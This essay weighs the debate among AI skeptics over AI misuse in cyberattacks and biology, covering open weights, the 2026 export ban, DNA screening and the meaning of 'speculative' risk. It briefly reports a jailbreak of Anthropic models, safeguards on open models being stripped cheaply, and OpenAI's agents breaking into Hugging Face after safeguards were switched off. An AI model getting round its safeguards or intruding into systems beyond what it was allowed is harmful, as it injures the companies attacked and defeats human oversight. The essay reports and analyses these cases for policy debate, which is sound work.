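Narayanan and Kapoor want to put most defenses where attacks arrive. Against phishing, they recommend filters that scan incoming mail, browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that prevent unauthorized access, and training for staff. Against intrusions, they recommend better patching and more bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. They would extend these bounties beyond technology companies and have experts use AI to test the defenses of schools, hospitals and power grids before criminals do. For biology, they want suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA and governments to track access to dangerous materials.

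These measures work just as well against an attacker who has never used a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor write that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, and that whatever stops ordinary bioterrorists will also stop those who use AI. Their argument is mostly right about the kind of defense needed, but it does little to establish how much is needed. Controls that are adequate when a few hundred people could carry out an attack may be inadequate when several thousand could.

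AI can also improve defenses. Google has added language models to the fuzzers it uses to test open-source software. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if developers made their models useless at finding flaws, defenders would lose a good tool while motivated attackers trained their own models.

Even someone who expects superintelligence next year can support most of these measures, such as better email filters. But Narayanan and Kapoor also count open-weight releases as a way to build resilience, because these releases give more defenders access to capable models. They admit that open releases might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever exists. Publishing weights could also do harm with ordinary AI, because attackers can use them too, whereas a better email filter helps only defenders.

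### The exchange with Derek Thompson

In his May 2026 essay, Thompson described the view that AI is abnormal as one that "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" that would stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. He concluded that AI was abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor took this as support for such regulations and argued against them in their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They acknowledge that he was vague about what the regulations would be, so they had to supply some of the proposals they argued against.

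AI deflationists consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, especially when a milder measure would do. They also consider it more extraordinary if it burdens someone who isn't directly responsible, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. The same applies if officials bypass the normal process through an emergency declaration or executive order. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be.

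By this standard, they consider export controls on chips modest, and they think voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time. They worry most that restrictions would escalate. Anyone can copy open weights, so a government determined to stop a capability from spreading would have to restrict open models, and then perhaps license developers and approve each release. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop.

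Deflationists argue that nuclear nonproliferation has been enormously expensive, but that governments could partly enforce it because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent. Advanced chips come closest, but they limit who can train a powerful model much more than who can copy one.

AI deflationists also cite earlier attempts to restrict information. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions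 on encryption, which online banking now depends on.

Encryption is an imperfect comparison because it mainly protects its user, whereas a working exploit protects nobody. A defender may still need an exploit to show that a flaw is serious.

Their other precedent, automated bug-finding tools called fuzzers, is a closer match. Fuzzers have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, and anyone could download them. They made software safer because defenders adopted them widely and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. But fuzzers find crashes, and a person usually still has to turn a crash into an attack. Mythos's largest gains over earlier models were in turning crashes into attacks.

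Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in the internet's early years, worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) caused billions of dollars in damage and 15-year-olds took down major shopping sites. They write that government action might have reduced the harm. Society could tolerate learning from those mistakes because it could repair the damage, which would not be true of a pandemic.

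### How much a few months are worth

Narayanan and Kapoor say that publicly available models trail the best ones by "at most a few months, not years", so restrictions can provide a delay of only a few months at most. For cybersecurity, later measurements mostly support them. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was only 4 to 7 months behind. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, similarly found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's cyber abilities were level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

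The gap narrowed further on at least one test after Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but that both models beat it at developing exploits.

In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. The claim appears in a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The report's foreword doesn't name the developer, which may have had commercial reasons to warn about the model. If the claim is right, open models caught up a little sooner than the 6 to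 12 months Anthropic had predicted in May.

A five-month delay could be valuable if defenders used it well. Aspen Digital reports that the median time to fully fix a flaw in the federal government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities has risen from 32 days to 43. If an organization patched half of its remaining vulnerable computers every 43 days, about 9% of those vulnerable at the start would still be vulnerable after five months. For a hospital that took 120 days to halve the number, the figure would be 42%, and a longer delay would help it much more than the first organization.

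This assumes that a patch exists, and most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known fix in November, so five months of restriction helped defenders less than it might have. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the money should go to defenses. But the delay was still worth having, because if open models had matched Mythos in April, attackers would have had that capability when even fewer of the flaws had patches.

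Narayanan and Kapoor write that "the same analysis applies to biosecurity", but their case is weaker there. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight. In 2020, Britain and the United States authorized their first vaccines against the new coronavirus about 11 months after its genome was published. This was exceptionally fast, and most people still waited months longer for a dose.

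A five-month delay is too short to immunize a population against a new virus, and it may be too short to tighten controls on DNA orders. The United States allowed 340 days to phase in its new screening rules. The case for delaying a dangerous model is therefore stronger when defenses take longer to put in place, although longer delays are harder to enforce. Open models also don't necessarily lag further behind closed ones in biology. In August 2025, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored about as well on external biology tests as its closed model o3, released four months earlier.

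### The 2026 dispute over open weights

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for companies to share their most capable models with the government up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of a reported jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The export restriction had every feature that Narayanan and Kapoor consider extraordinary. It was precautionary, it applied to the developer, and the executive branch imposed it without new legislation.

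The ban was also short-lived. The Commerce Department lifted it on June 30, and Anthropic then described how it had tried the same jailbreak on less capable commercial models. Aspen Digital took this account as an indirect criticism of the ban.

LeCun, who had compared the ban to banning the printing press, also thought it would have little effect, according to TechCentral.ie. He said the real flaw was that American models were closed, while many new Chinese ones were at least open-weight. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 four days after the ban began gave him some support. But GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6, which had been far worse than Mythos Preview at finishing exploits. In June the restricted models could still do things that no open model could, but by September this was much less clear.

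A security consultant told Axios that users of Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). A month later, Hugging Face used the same model to investigate the intrusion into its systems.

In mid-July the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Aspen Digital describes as China's largest open-weight model at the time. British and American government testers found that its cyber abilities were better than GLM-5.2's but well below those of the latest closed models. On July 20 the Trump administration was reported to be reviving plans to ban Chinese models. On July 24 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organizations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

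The signatories admit that developers can't recall published weights, but they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Narayanan and Kapoor also make the second point, citing the worms of the 2000s, which spread so widely partly because so many computers ran Windows.

The signatories also had commercial reasons to favor open weights. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out that none of the original 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, and Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open ones. But self-interest doesn't explain all the support. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed over the following weekend, but that Anthropic had not.

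OpenAI's support had limits. In August its president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art. Z.ai had staged the model's release, holding back the weights for two weeks. That is better than no delay, but it is only about a third of the 43-day median for fixing a flaw.

Hugging Face's experience is the best evidence for the letter's claim about defenders, but it supports a slightly broader claim, that a company under attack needs immediate access to a capable model that won't refuse to help. An open-weight model provides this, but a closed one might too, if its developer had approved the company before the attack. The letter's signatories would reply that approval can be withdrawn, and the June export ban had just shown foreign customers how quickly this could happen.

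The House committees' report, published on November 20, is mostly about American companies' dependence on Chinese models. The two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare these models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) says DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one of its Chinese models. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and the committees acknowledge that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customer data to China.

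The chairmen warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model for a few thousand dollars of computing. They also describe attacks on several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals use open models, but it doesn't establish whether this attacker would have failed without one.

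Their first recommendation is to "Build the American Alternative", meaning American open-weight models that can compete with the Chinese ones. This may reduce dependence on China, but it would not prevent misuse, since a criminal can download an American model just as easily. The chairmen and Nvidia disagree about Chinese models, but both want more powerful open models. Someone worried mainly about bioterrorism would have reason to object to both proposals.

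### Who pays for resilience

Resilience is hard to build, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments' record so far has been underwhelming. It requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which they say the US government isn't known for being good at. Restricting an AI company is easier because the president can often do it alone. They write that it is also "morally satisfying" because most of the burden falls on the companies that created the risk.

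The government has since done somewhat more. The June executive order directed CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to help state and local authorities and critical infrastructure operators get security tools. In July the administration announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws. But Aspen Digital found few public details about how Gold Eagle would choose which flaws to fix first, or how it would help organizations that couldn't afford to fix them. It also warned that giving defenders AI tools without people to check the results "delivers noise without signal".

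Resilience compares less favorably with restrictions than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. They are right that restrictions won't stop everyone, but the well-funded program they recommend doesn't exist yet, so it can't protect a small-town hospital whose network is unpatched today. They answer that relying on restrictions would be even worse, because a single breakthrough in cheap training could spread dangerous capabilities to everyone before society had prepared. That is a good reason to start preparing now, but a government can do so while temporarily restricting the most dangerous models.

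Narayanan and Kapoor don't entirely reject this combination. They say that restricting access "might be helpful in the short run" and that Project Glasswing is important but insufficient. They therefore disagree with supporters of restrictions mainly about how long the restrictions should last, how much force governments should use to maintain them, and whether politicians would still fund defenses after imposing them.

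### Screening DNA orders

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is probably the most widely supported biological defense. Laboratories order custom-made DNA from specialist companies or make it themselves on benchtop machines. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer is legitimate.

In June 2026, Kapoor signed *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, an open letter asking Congress to require screening. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Kevin Esvelt, the senior author on the two MIT studies. The signatories call the evidence about AI's present effect on biological threats "genuinely mixed" and write that support for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI, which makes screening unusually easy for a deflationist to support.

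The US government had required some screening since 2024 as a condition of research funding, but relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace those rules. The replacement appeared on November 5, 2026, 15 months after its deadline, and takes full effect in October 2027.

*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesizers must not run jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorized.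 Violators can lose their funding and be barred from new federal funding for up to five years.

The policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. Suppliers may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for it. NIST's duties also depend on funding. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move to verified screening real progress but said NIST must do a lot of work quickly without knowing whether the money will come (Wang, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by Science magazine).

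When only some suppliers screen, attackers are more likely to avoid screening than the coverage figure suggests. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Monrad and colleagues at the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. At exactly 80%, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would face screening four times in five, but an attacker would look for the other fifth. They therefore also want to keep would-be attackers from learning which suppliers are lax.

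Screening software also has to keep up with AI, because biological design tools can propose altered versions of dangerous proteins that a simple comparison might miss. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports tests of four screening programs that their makers had recently updated to detect these altered versions. Two detected them reliably, and the other two improved after further upgrades. The paper still recommends developing new methods because design tools will improve too.

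Mandatory screening also poses a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's standard for extraordinary interventions. The November policy restricts people because of a possible future attack, burdens suppliers and researchers who have done nothing wrong, and rests on an executive order. By those criteria, it looks as extraordinary as the export ban on Mythos 5. The policy is easier to defend because screening places little burden on honest customers, targets a step that many attackers would need, and has the support of AI skeptics, AI companies and DNA suppliers. A restriction on models that was as effective and imposed as little burden would deserve the same treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger objection is that no such restriction is available, at least for models whose weights anyone can download.

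Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told Science that the policy applies only in the United States and that attackers can alter DNA without ordering it. She called screening one tool among many and wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful about foreign suppliers, because those that want American customers may adopt American standards without a treaty.

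Congress could extend screening to private customers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would cover every supplier selling to customers in the United States and require audits and realistic tests. NTI's specialists want Congress to combine the two pending bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, and pass the result early in the next session. The sponsors will have to reintroduce both bills if neither passes before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

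## Why some skeptics take misuse seriously and others call it speculative

Kapoor could sign the DNA screening letter alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because signing didn't require them to agree about AI. Deflationists disagree about most other misuse questions, even among themselves. Some worry about biological weapons, some mainly distrust the companies that issue the warnings, and some think the subject distracts from harm that is already happening.

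Khlaaf is mainly interested in who decides how much danger is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, argue that legislatures and regulators should decide this, and that AI companies have taken the decision for themselves. Bender and Hanna have mostly discussed other harms. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), they attacked a panel on superintelligence hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. Two weeks earlier, in *Hotter Than (AI) Hell* (2026), they had discussed criminals who use AI to impersonate people on video calls.

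| | Biological risk | Cyber risk | Main reason | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Best addressed "at the procurement and screening stages" (2025) | Powerful AI often helps defenders more than attackers (2025) | Harm depends on context "that the model often lacks" (2025) | Defenses outside the model, and resilience (2025) |
| Marcus | "Even a tiny effect could literally be world-changing" (2024) | The Mythos announcement was "overblown" (April 2026) | Flawed AI is dangerous if it has many users and access to the outside world (2023) | Peer review and a larger, preregistered trial (2024) |
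| LeCun | | "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion" (2026) | Companies scare people with "dubious studies" (2025) | Safety measures, but not "blocking the spread of knowledge" (2026) |
| Bender and Hanna | | Deepfake fraud is a real problem that the industry created (April 2026) | The talk of superintelligence is about "something imagined" (May 2026) | Accountability for the people who build AI and connect it to critical systems (May 2026) |
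| Khlaaf | | Using software for crime is "not novel" (2025) | Developers have a stake in the risk levels they set (2025) | Publicly agreed risk limits and established safety engineering (2025) |
| Newport | | Mythos is solid but incremental progress (2026) | Older models could already find software flaws (2026) | |

An empty cell doesn't mean the person has no view. Khlaaf's row comes from the paper she wrote with West. Deepfake fraud is closer to phishing than to breaking into a network. None of these statements is a claim that misuse is impossible.

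### What "speculative" means

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when we don't know whether the true risk is zero and further observation could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, so the true chance was 0% or 100%, and the 2% reflected only the imprecision of the measurements. Further measurements settled the matter. If an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, most of the uncertainty exists because nobody can know how events will unfold, and further observation is unlikely to change that.

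Some skeptics call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether its true probability is zero and research might settle the question. An asteroid that may or may not be on course to hit Earth is a speculative risk, but nuclear war is not, because its probability is known to be above zero.

Some AI deflationists call catastrophic misalignment speculative because the danger depends on assumptions that may be false and that research could test. Their example is the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's resources to do it. They argue that a system this literal-minded would fail long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it.

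This reassurance doesn't carry over to misuse, because a criminal has no reason to switch off a tool that helps him break the law. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that it does, and they write in the same essay that they are more concerned about people who use AI for their own ends, including terrorism and cyberwarfare. They call misalignment "(by far) the most speculative" of the risks they discuss, which suggests that some risks are more speculative than others, although their definition treats every risk as either speculative or not.

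By that definition, AI-assisted cyberattacks are not speculative, since criminals and spies have already carried them out. Biological misuse is harder to classify because it combines two kinds of uncertainty. Whether a particular model helps a novice grow a virus is like the asteroid question, because the answer might be no and researchers could find out with a large enough experiment. Whether somebody with that model will try to start a pandemic is more like the nuclear question. Until someone runs the experiment, a skeptic can therefore say that the biological risk added by a given model is speculative in the strict sense. The risk of bioterrorism itself was not speculative even before chatbots existed, because people had already carried out biological attacks.

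Other skeptics use "speculative" more loosely, for any harm that hasn't happened yet or that they find far-fetched. In their notes to a June 2024 podcast episode, *About That 'Dangerous Capabilities' Fanfiction*, Bender and Hanna accused Google DeepMind of "wild speculations" about what language models might do. In this sense, a nuclear war that destroyed both sides would also be speculative, but hardly anyone thinks governments should ignore it for that reason.

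Khlaaf and West use "speculative" mostly for claims that nobody can verify. They complain that AI companies promise their models won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a number. This is a good objection to a vague promise, but a poor one to the claim that a novice with a particular chatbot is more likely to complete specific laboratory tasks, because researchers have tested that claim.

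When Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative, they see a reason to research it, whereas people who use the word loosely usually mean that the discussion should move on. Narayanan and Kapoor want more funding for studies of how attackers actually use AI, a subject on which they see a "striking dearth of knowledge". They point out that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms, draws on news reports and so reflects journalists' choices about what to cover.

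### Does unreliability make a tool harmless?

The case for reassurance is strongest for long tasks, where mistakes accumulate. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time and can't undo mistakes will complete a 32-step attack only about 3% of the time.

Bender seemed to rate reliability even lower in the May 2026 episode, where she described agents as text extruders connected to other software "so that you can have random actions taken in the world". If the actions really were random, attackers would gain almost nothing. Choosing randomly between just two options at each step would complete a 32-step attack about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Mythos Preview is unreliable, but its actions are far from random. It completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the rate expected of a model that gets each step right about 96% of the time and can never recover from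 an error.

Bender and Hanna still see a danger, which they think comes from connecting AI systems to other software. Hanna said the important things are the "hooks" people give the software and how much control they hand over.

Khlaaf and West make this argument about military AI. They say that armed forces are adopting language models for intelligence work and target selection without the testing that a weapon or a power plant would get, and that failures could kill civilians. The models also give enemies a new target, because the armed forces share models and training data with the commercial market, where an enemy might tamper with them. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use. Adopting unreliable AI can therefore expose a defender to cyberattack even if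 the attacker has no AI.

Khlaaf and West also reproduce a scale that engineers use for protective systems, such as an emergency shutdown. At the lowest level, the system may fail up to 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest, no more than 0.01%. A model that fails 7 times in 10 doesn't come close to the lowest level, but an intruder might still find it very useful.

The standards differ so much because an attacker may need only one success, whereas a protective system has to work every time. The same model can therefore be too unreliable for a hospital to depend on but reliable enough for someone who wants to attack the hospital. If each intrusion attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of getting in at least once. A protective system that works 99% of the time has an 18% chance of failing at least once in 20 emergencies.

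Skeptics who find models' unreliability reassuring are right where failure sets the attacker back badly, as it does in a laboratory, but this protection weakens as models improve.

Carelessness can also turn a model into a reliable attacker when nobody meant to use it as one, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In *The OpenAI "rogue AI" that wasn't*, the blogger ndurner reports that Khlaaf called the press coverage of that attack abysmal. The blogger objects to the word "rogue" because OpenAI had set the goal, switched off the safeguards and left a path to the internet open. That is a fair way to assign blame, but it doesn't make the model any less able to break into a company.

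### Do companies' interests discredit their warnings?

In November 2025, LeCun dismissed Anthropic's report on the Chinese espionage campaign and accused the company of regulatory capture, which means getting the government to write rules that favor one's own business. He thought the aim was to burden developers of open models. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, has also accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder.

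Another version of the charge is that OpenAI uses stories about frightening models to attract investors. *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story*, an article from July 2026, argues that the company still needs ever larger investments, and that the Hugging Face story continues a media campaign it has run since it announced GPT-2 in 2019.

A warning from an interested party is weaker evidence than one from a neutral party, but it is still evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If an independent tester warns about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a warning from the tester raises the chance to 69%. If a company that profits from alarm warns about 90% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones, its warning raises the chance only to 27%. The company's motive is a good reason to ask for better evidence, but it doesn't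 show that the model is safe.

Reassuring claims deserve the same skepticism, since they can also serve the commercial interests of those who make them. OpenAI was selling GPT-4 when it reported in 2024 that the model gave at most a mild uplift in biology. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving away open models, when he accused Anthropic of trying to shut such models out. In July 2026 Nvidia set up the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose more than 40 members promised to share open security tools. In his Platformer column, Newton called the alliance mostly a lobbying effort to present open models as safety tools while governments were considering limits on them. (His fiancé works at Anthropic, which had stayed out of the open letter that Nvidia organized.) In the same issue, Ella Markianos wrote that OpenAI signed the letter although it had reportedly lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models.

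Supporters of open models were making a self-serving argument, but Markianos accepted that they had a point because Hugging Face had needed an open model to investigate the attack. Newton compared people who answer AI warnings with "follow the money" to those who say climate scientists are in it for the money. The comparison is a little unfair to the skeptics, since a company that reports on its own product has a much more direct interest than a university scientist who studies the climate.

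Bender and Hanna distrust both sides. Maréchal, a guest on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, complained that effective altruists, whose movement funds much of AI safety research, were spending heavily on congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. Bender said that anyone who traced the money would see that neither the effective altruists nor their opponents on the tech right represent most people. By November the podcast's notes described leading Democrats as deepening their ties with "AI safety" grifters. Distrusting both sides is more consistent than suspecting only the companies that warn of danger. But if everyone in the dispute has a motive, we can't use motives to tell who is right about the danger.

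Newport doubts that there is any strategy behind AI executives' alarming predictions. On his podcast, *Deep Questions*, he considered why they keep predicting, for example, that AI will soon automate nearly all office work, when this must frighten their customers. "I don't think they were playing 4D chess," he said. He thinks they were talking the way everyone they knew was talking. If he is right, the warnings are sincere, but ten executives who repeat the same belief are closer to one independent source than to ten.

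### Who should set the limit

Khlaaf and West have a better version of the argument from self-interest, because it doesn't depend on anyone lying. They take it from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr thought engineers could estimate how many people a reactor was likely to kill, but that in a democracy they shouldn't decide how many deaths were acceptable in exchange for electricity, because that is a question about values. He saw experts who did both as a sign of an autocratic society.

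Khlaaf and West think AI companies now both set safety limits and argue that their own systems meet them. They cite Google DeepMind's safety framework, in which the company sets a target for its safeguards on the basis of a safety case. In ordinary engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets a limit somebody has already set. If a company instead sets the limit while making its case, it can choose one it already meets.

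The complaint that AI companies set their own safety standards also applies to misuse. Anthropic wrote the thresholds for biological weapons that it applies to its own models, and OpenAI wrote the definition of "High" capability that it applied to ChatGPT Agent. Even if both companies are scrupulous, nobody elected them to decide how much help with a virus an AI model may give.

Khlaaf and West's remedy fits misuse less well. They want engineers to test each system for a particular use, just as aviation regulators certify a particular design, not a "generic" vehicle. They think broad tests of a model's capabilities can't show that it is safe, which is right if an army wants to use it to pick targets. But terrorists don't tell the developer of a general chatbot how they plan to use it, so the developer has to consider what any of its millions of users might do. Capability tests have faults,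 but they are one of the few ways to find out. Khlaaf and West do allow that systematic safety thinking can improve such tests.

They also write that worries about misuse are "not novel", and give nuclear proliferation and cybercrime as earlier cases. Neither example is reassuring, because old problems can still get worse, and governments have spent decades and enormous sums on both of these.

### Does catastrophe crowd out present harm?

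In the May 2026 episode, Hanna said that Sanders mentioned data centers and labor at his panel but then spent most of it on superintelligence. This is an example of the distraction argument, that politicians have limited time and discussing imagined catastrophes leaves them less of it for workers or surveillance. When Bender asked Maréchal what the most important issues facing humanity were, she named the dismantling of liberal democracy, the treatment of immigrants and the war with Iran, which she said were documented and actually happening.

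Narayanan and Kapoor rank the risks similarly, in calmer language. They write that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press become far more important than the catastrophes, because these harms arise from people and organizations pursuing their own interests, with AI as an amplifier.

Khlaaf and West suggest a more specific way talk of catastrophe could do harm. They think companies use fears about existential risk and a race with China to justify putting AI into weapons and infrastructure quickly, with lower safety standards than the nuclear industry accepted during the Cold War. They also blame AI researchers for changing the meaning of "safety", which engineers use for keeping a system from harming people or its surroundings. They point out that safety engineering makes power plants reliable, yet once the word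 had come to suggest the hypothetical intentions of a superintelligence, Vice President JD Vance could dismiss "hand-wringing about safety" and call for "reliable power plants" in the same speech.

This argument is much stronger against talk of superintelligence than against concern about misuse. For example, in *Hotter Than (AI) Hell* on Bender and Hanna's own podcast, Hanna read out the story of Arup, an engineering firm that lost $25 million in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong had authorized transfers during a video call in which every other participant, including the apparent finance chief, was a deepfake. Neither host called this imaginary. Bender was angry that the industry had created the problem and was now selling the solution. One of Sam Altman's companies offers a service that checks whether people in Zoom meetings are human, in exchange for users' money and biometric data.

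So Bender and Hanna do take misuse seriously when there is a victim. By the same test, they should take seriously the 2026 attacks on Ukrainian organizations and on roughly 200 customers of a software provider, in which Anthropic says the attackers used AI agents. They may doubt Anthropic's account of how much the AI did, but these victims, like Arup, have already suffered losses. When they turned to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in August, the show notes put "cyber incident" in quotation marks and moved directly to Altman's claim that the Singularity had arrived. The notes did attribute the incident to OpenAI's "products", which places responsibility where Bender and Hanna think it belongs.

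The claim that one worry displaces another is also a factual claim, and they offer little evidence for it. Bender mentioned that one of Chuck Schumer's nine AI Insight Forums in the Senate was entirely about catastrophic risk, which leaves eight that weren't. Narayanan and Kapoor report that state legislators introduced 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens of them. The fight over California's AI safety bill happened that same year, so a loud argument about catastrophe evidently didn't stop legislators from working on other things, though they might have done more without it.

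Many defenses against misuse also serve the people whom Bender and Hanna worry about. A hospital that patches its network is safer from ordinary ransomware as well as from AI agents, and preparing hospitals for any epidemic is public health work that would also help against an AI-designed virus. Defenses that help only in a catastrophe do compete for money and attention. An expensive program to prevent a hypothetical AI-designed virus, for example, could take money from public health.

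### Should a small chance of a pandemic outweigh weak evidence?

Marcus's 2024 post on OpenAI's biology study makes the best short case for taking misuse seriously. If an AI model equips "even one team of lunatics" to make and spread one pathogen as deadly as Covid-19, he wrote, it will be an enormous deal. It is therefore little comfort that most attackers would fail or that a small study found no significant effect. He added that GPT-5 might get a malicious expert over the last obstacle even if GPT-4 couldn't.

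Marcus compared the problem to viruses. Perhaps only one virus in a trillion is as deadly as the one that causes Covid-19, but the fact that the others were harmless didn't protect anyone in 2020. The comparison shows why an average can mislead, but it exaggerates the risk. Marcus cites an estimate of about 10^31 viruses on Earth, so even a one-in-a-trillion event would happen constantly. People who want to start a pandemic are very rare, and if each attempt has only a small chance of success, the overall risk may stay small.

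Narayanan and Kapoor reject the kind of calculation the argument seems to depend on. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds of a hand from the deck. Neither method is available for AI catastrophes, so the published figures are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose a pandemic would kill 10 million people, and forecasters put the yearly chance that AI causes one between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The expected number of deaths is then between 10 and 10,000 a year. A government could justify either doing nothing or licensing every developer, depending on which figure it used.

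They add that nobody can reliably measure the benefits lost when governments restrict AI, and that restrictions might even increase the danger. They also object on principle that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. By that standard, a guess about a very unlikely disaster is weak grounds for a ban, however bad the disaster would be.

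These are good reasons to distrust the numbers, but a government that can't calculate a risk still has to decide whether to act. Doing nothing is safe only if the risk is low, so that choice relies on a guess about the probability just as much as a ban does.

Starr's work, which Khlaaf and West recommend, can account for Marcus's worry. Engineers who followed him distinguish individual risk, the chance that a given person dies in a year, from societal risk, the chance of one event that kills many people. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of everyday risks that people accept. If AI created a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 8 million of the world's 8 billion people, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year, or 1 per million people, a hundredth of Starr's limit. That would be acceptable judged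 by individual risk alone, but few people would accept it, because the deaths would all come at once and might overwhelm hospitals and governments. Starr thought democracies considered both kinds of risk when they set limits.

More burdensome responses should require stronger evidence. Weak evidence is enough to justify an inexpensive measure that is easy to reverse and useful anyway, such as screening DNA orders, or to justify spending a few million dollars on the better experiment Marcus asked for. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all this, since they favor policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. A permanent ban on open models would need much better evidence, because its downsides are large and certain while its benefit depends on a series of guesses.

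Without a limit of this kind, the rare-catastrophe argument would also justify closing university microbiology departments, since one of the thousands of people they teach might someday start a pandemic. Nobody proposes that, so a skeptic can reasonably ask what makes a chatbot different. The answer has to be evidence that the chatbot helps people cause such harm, even if that evidence is only suggestive.

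### Marcus on biology and on Mythos

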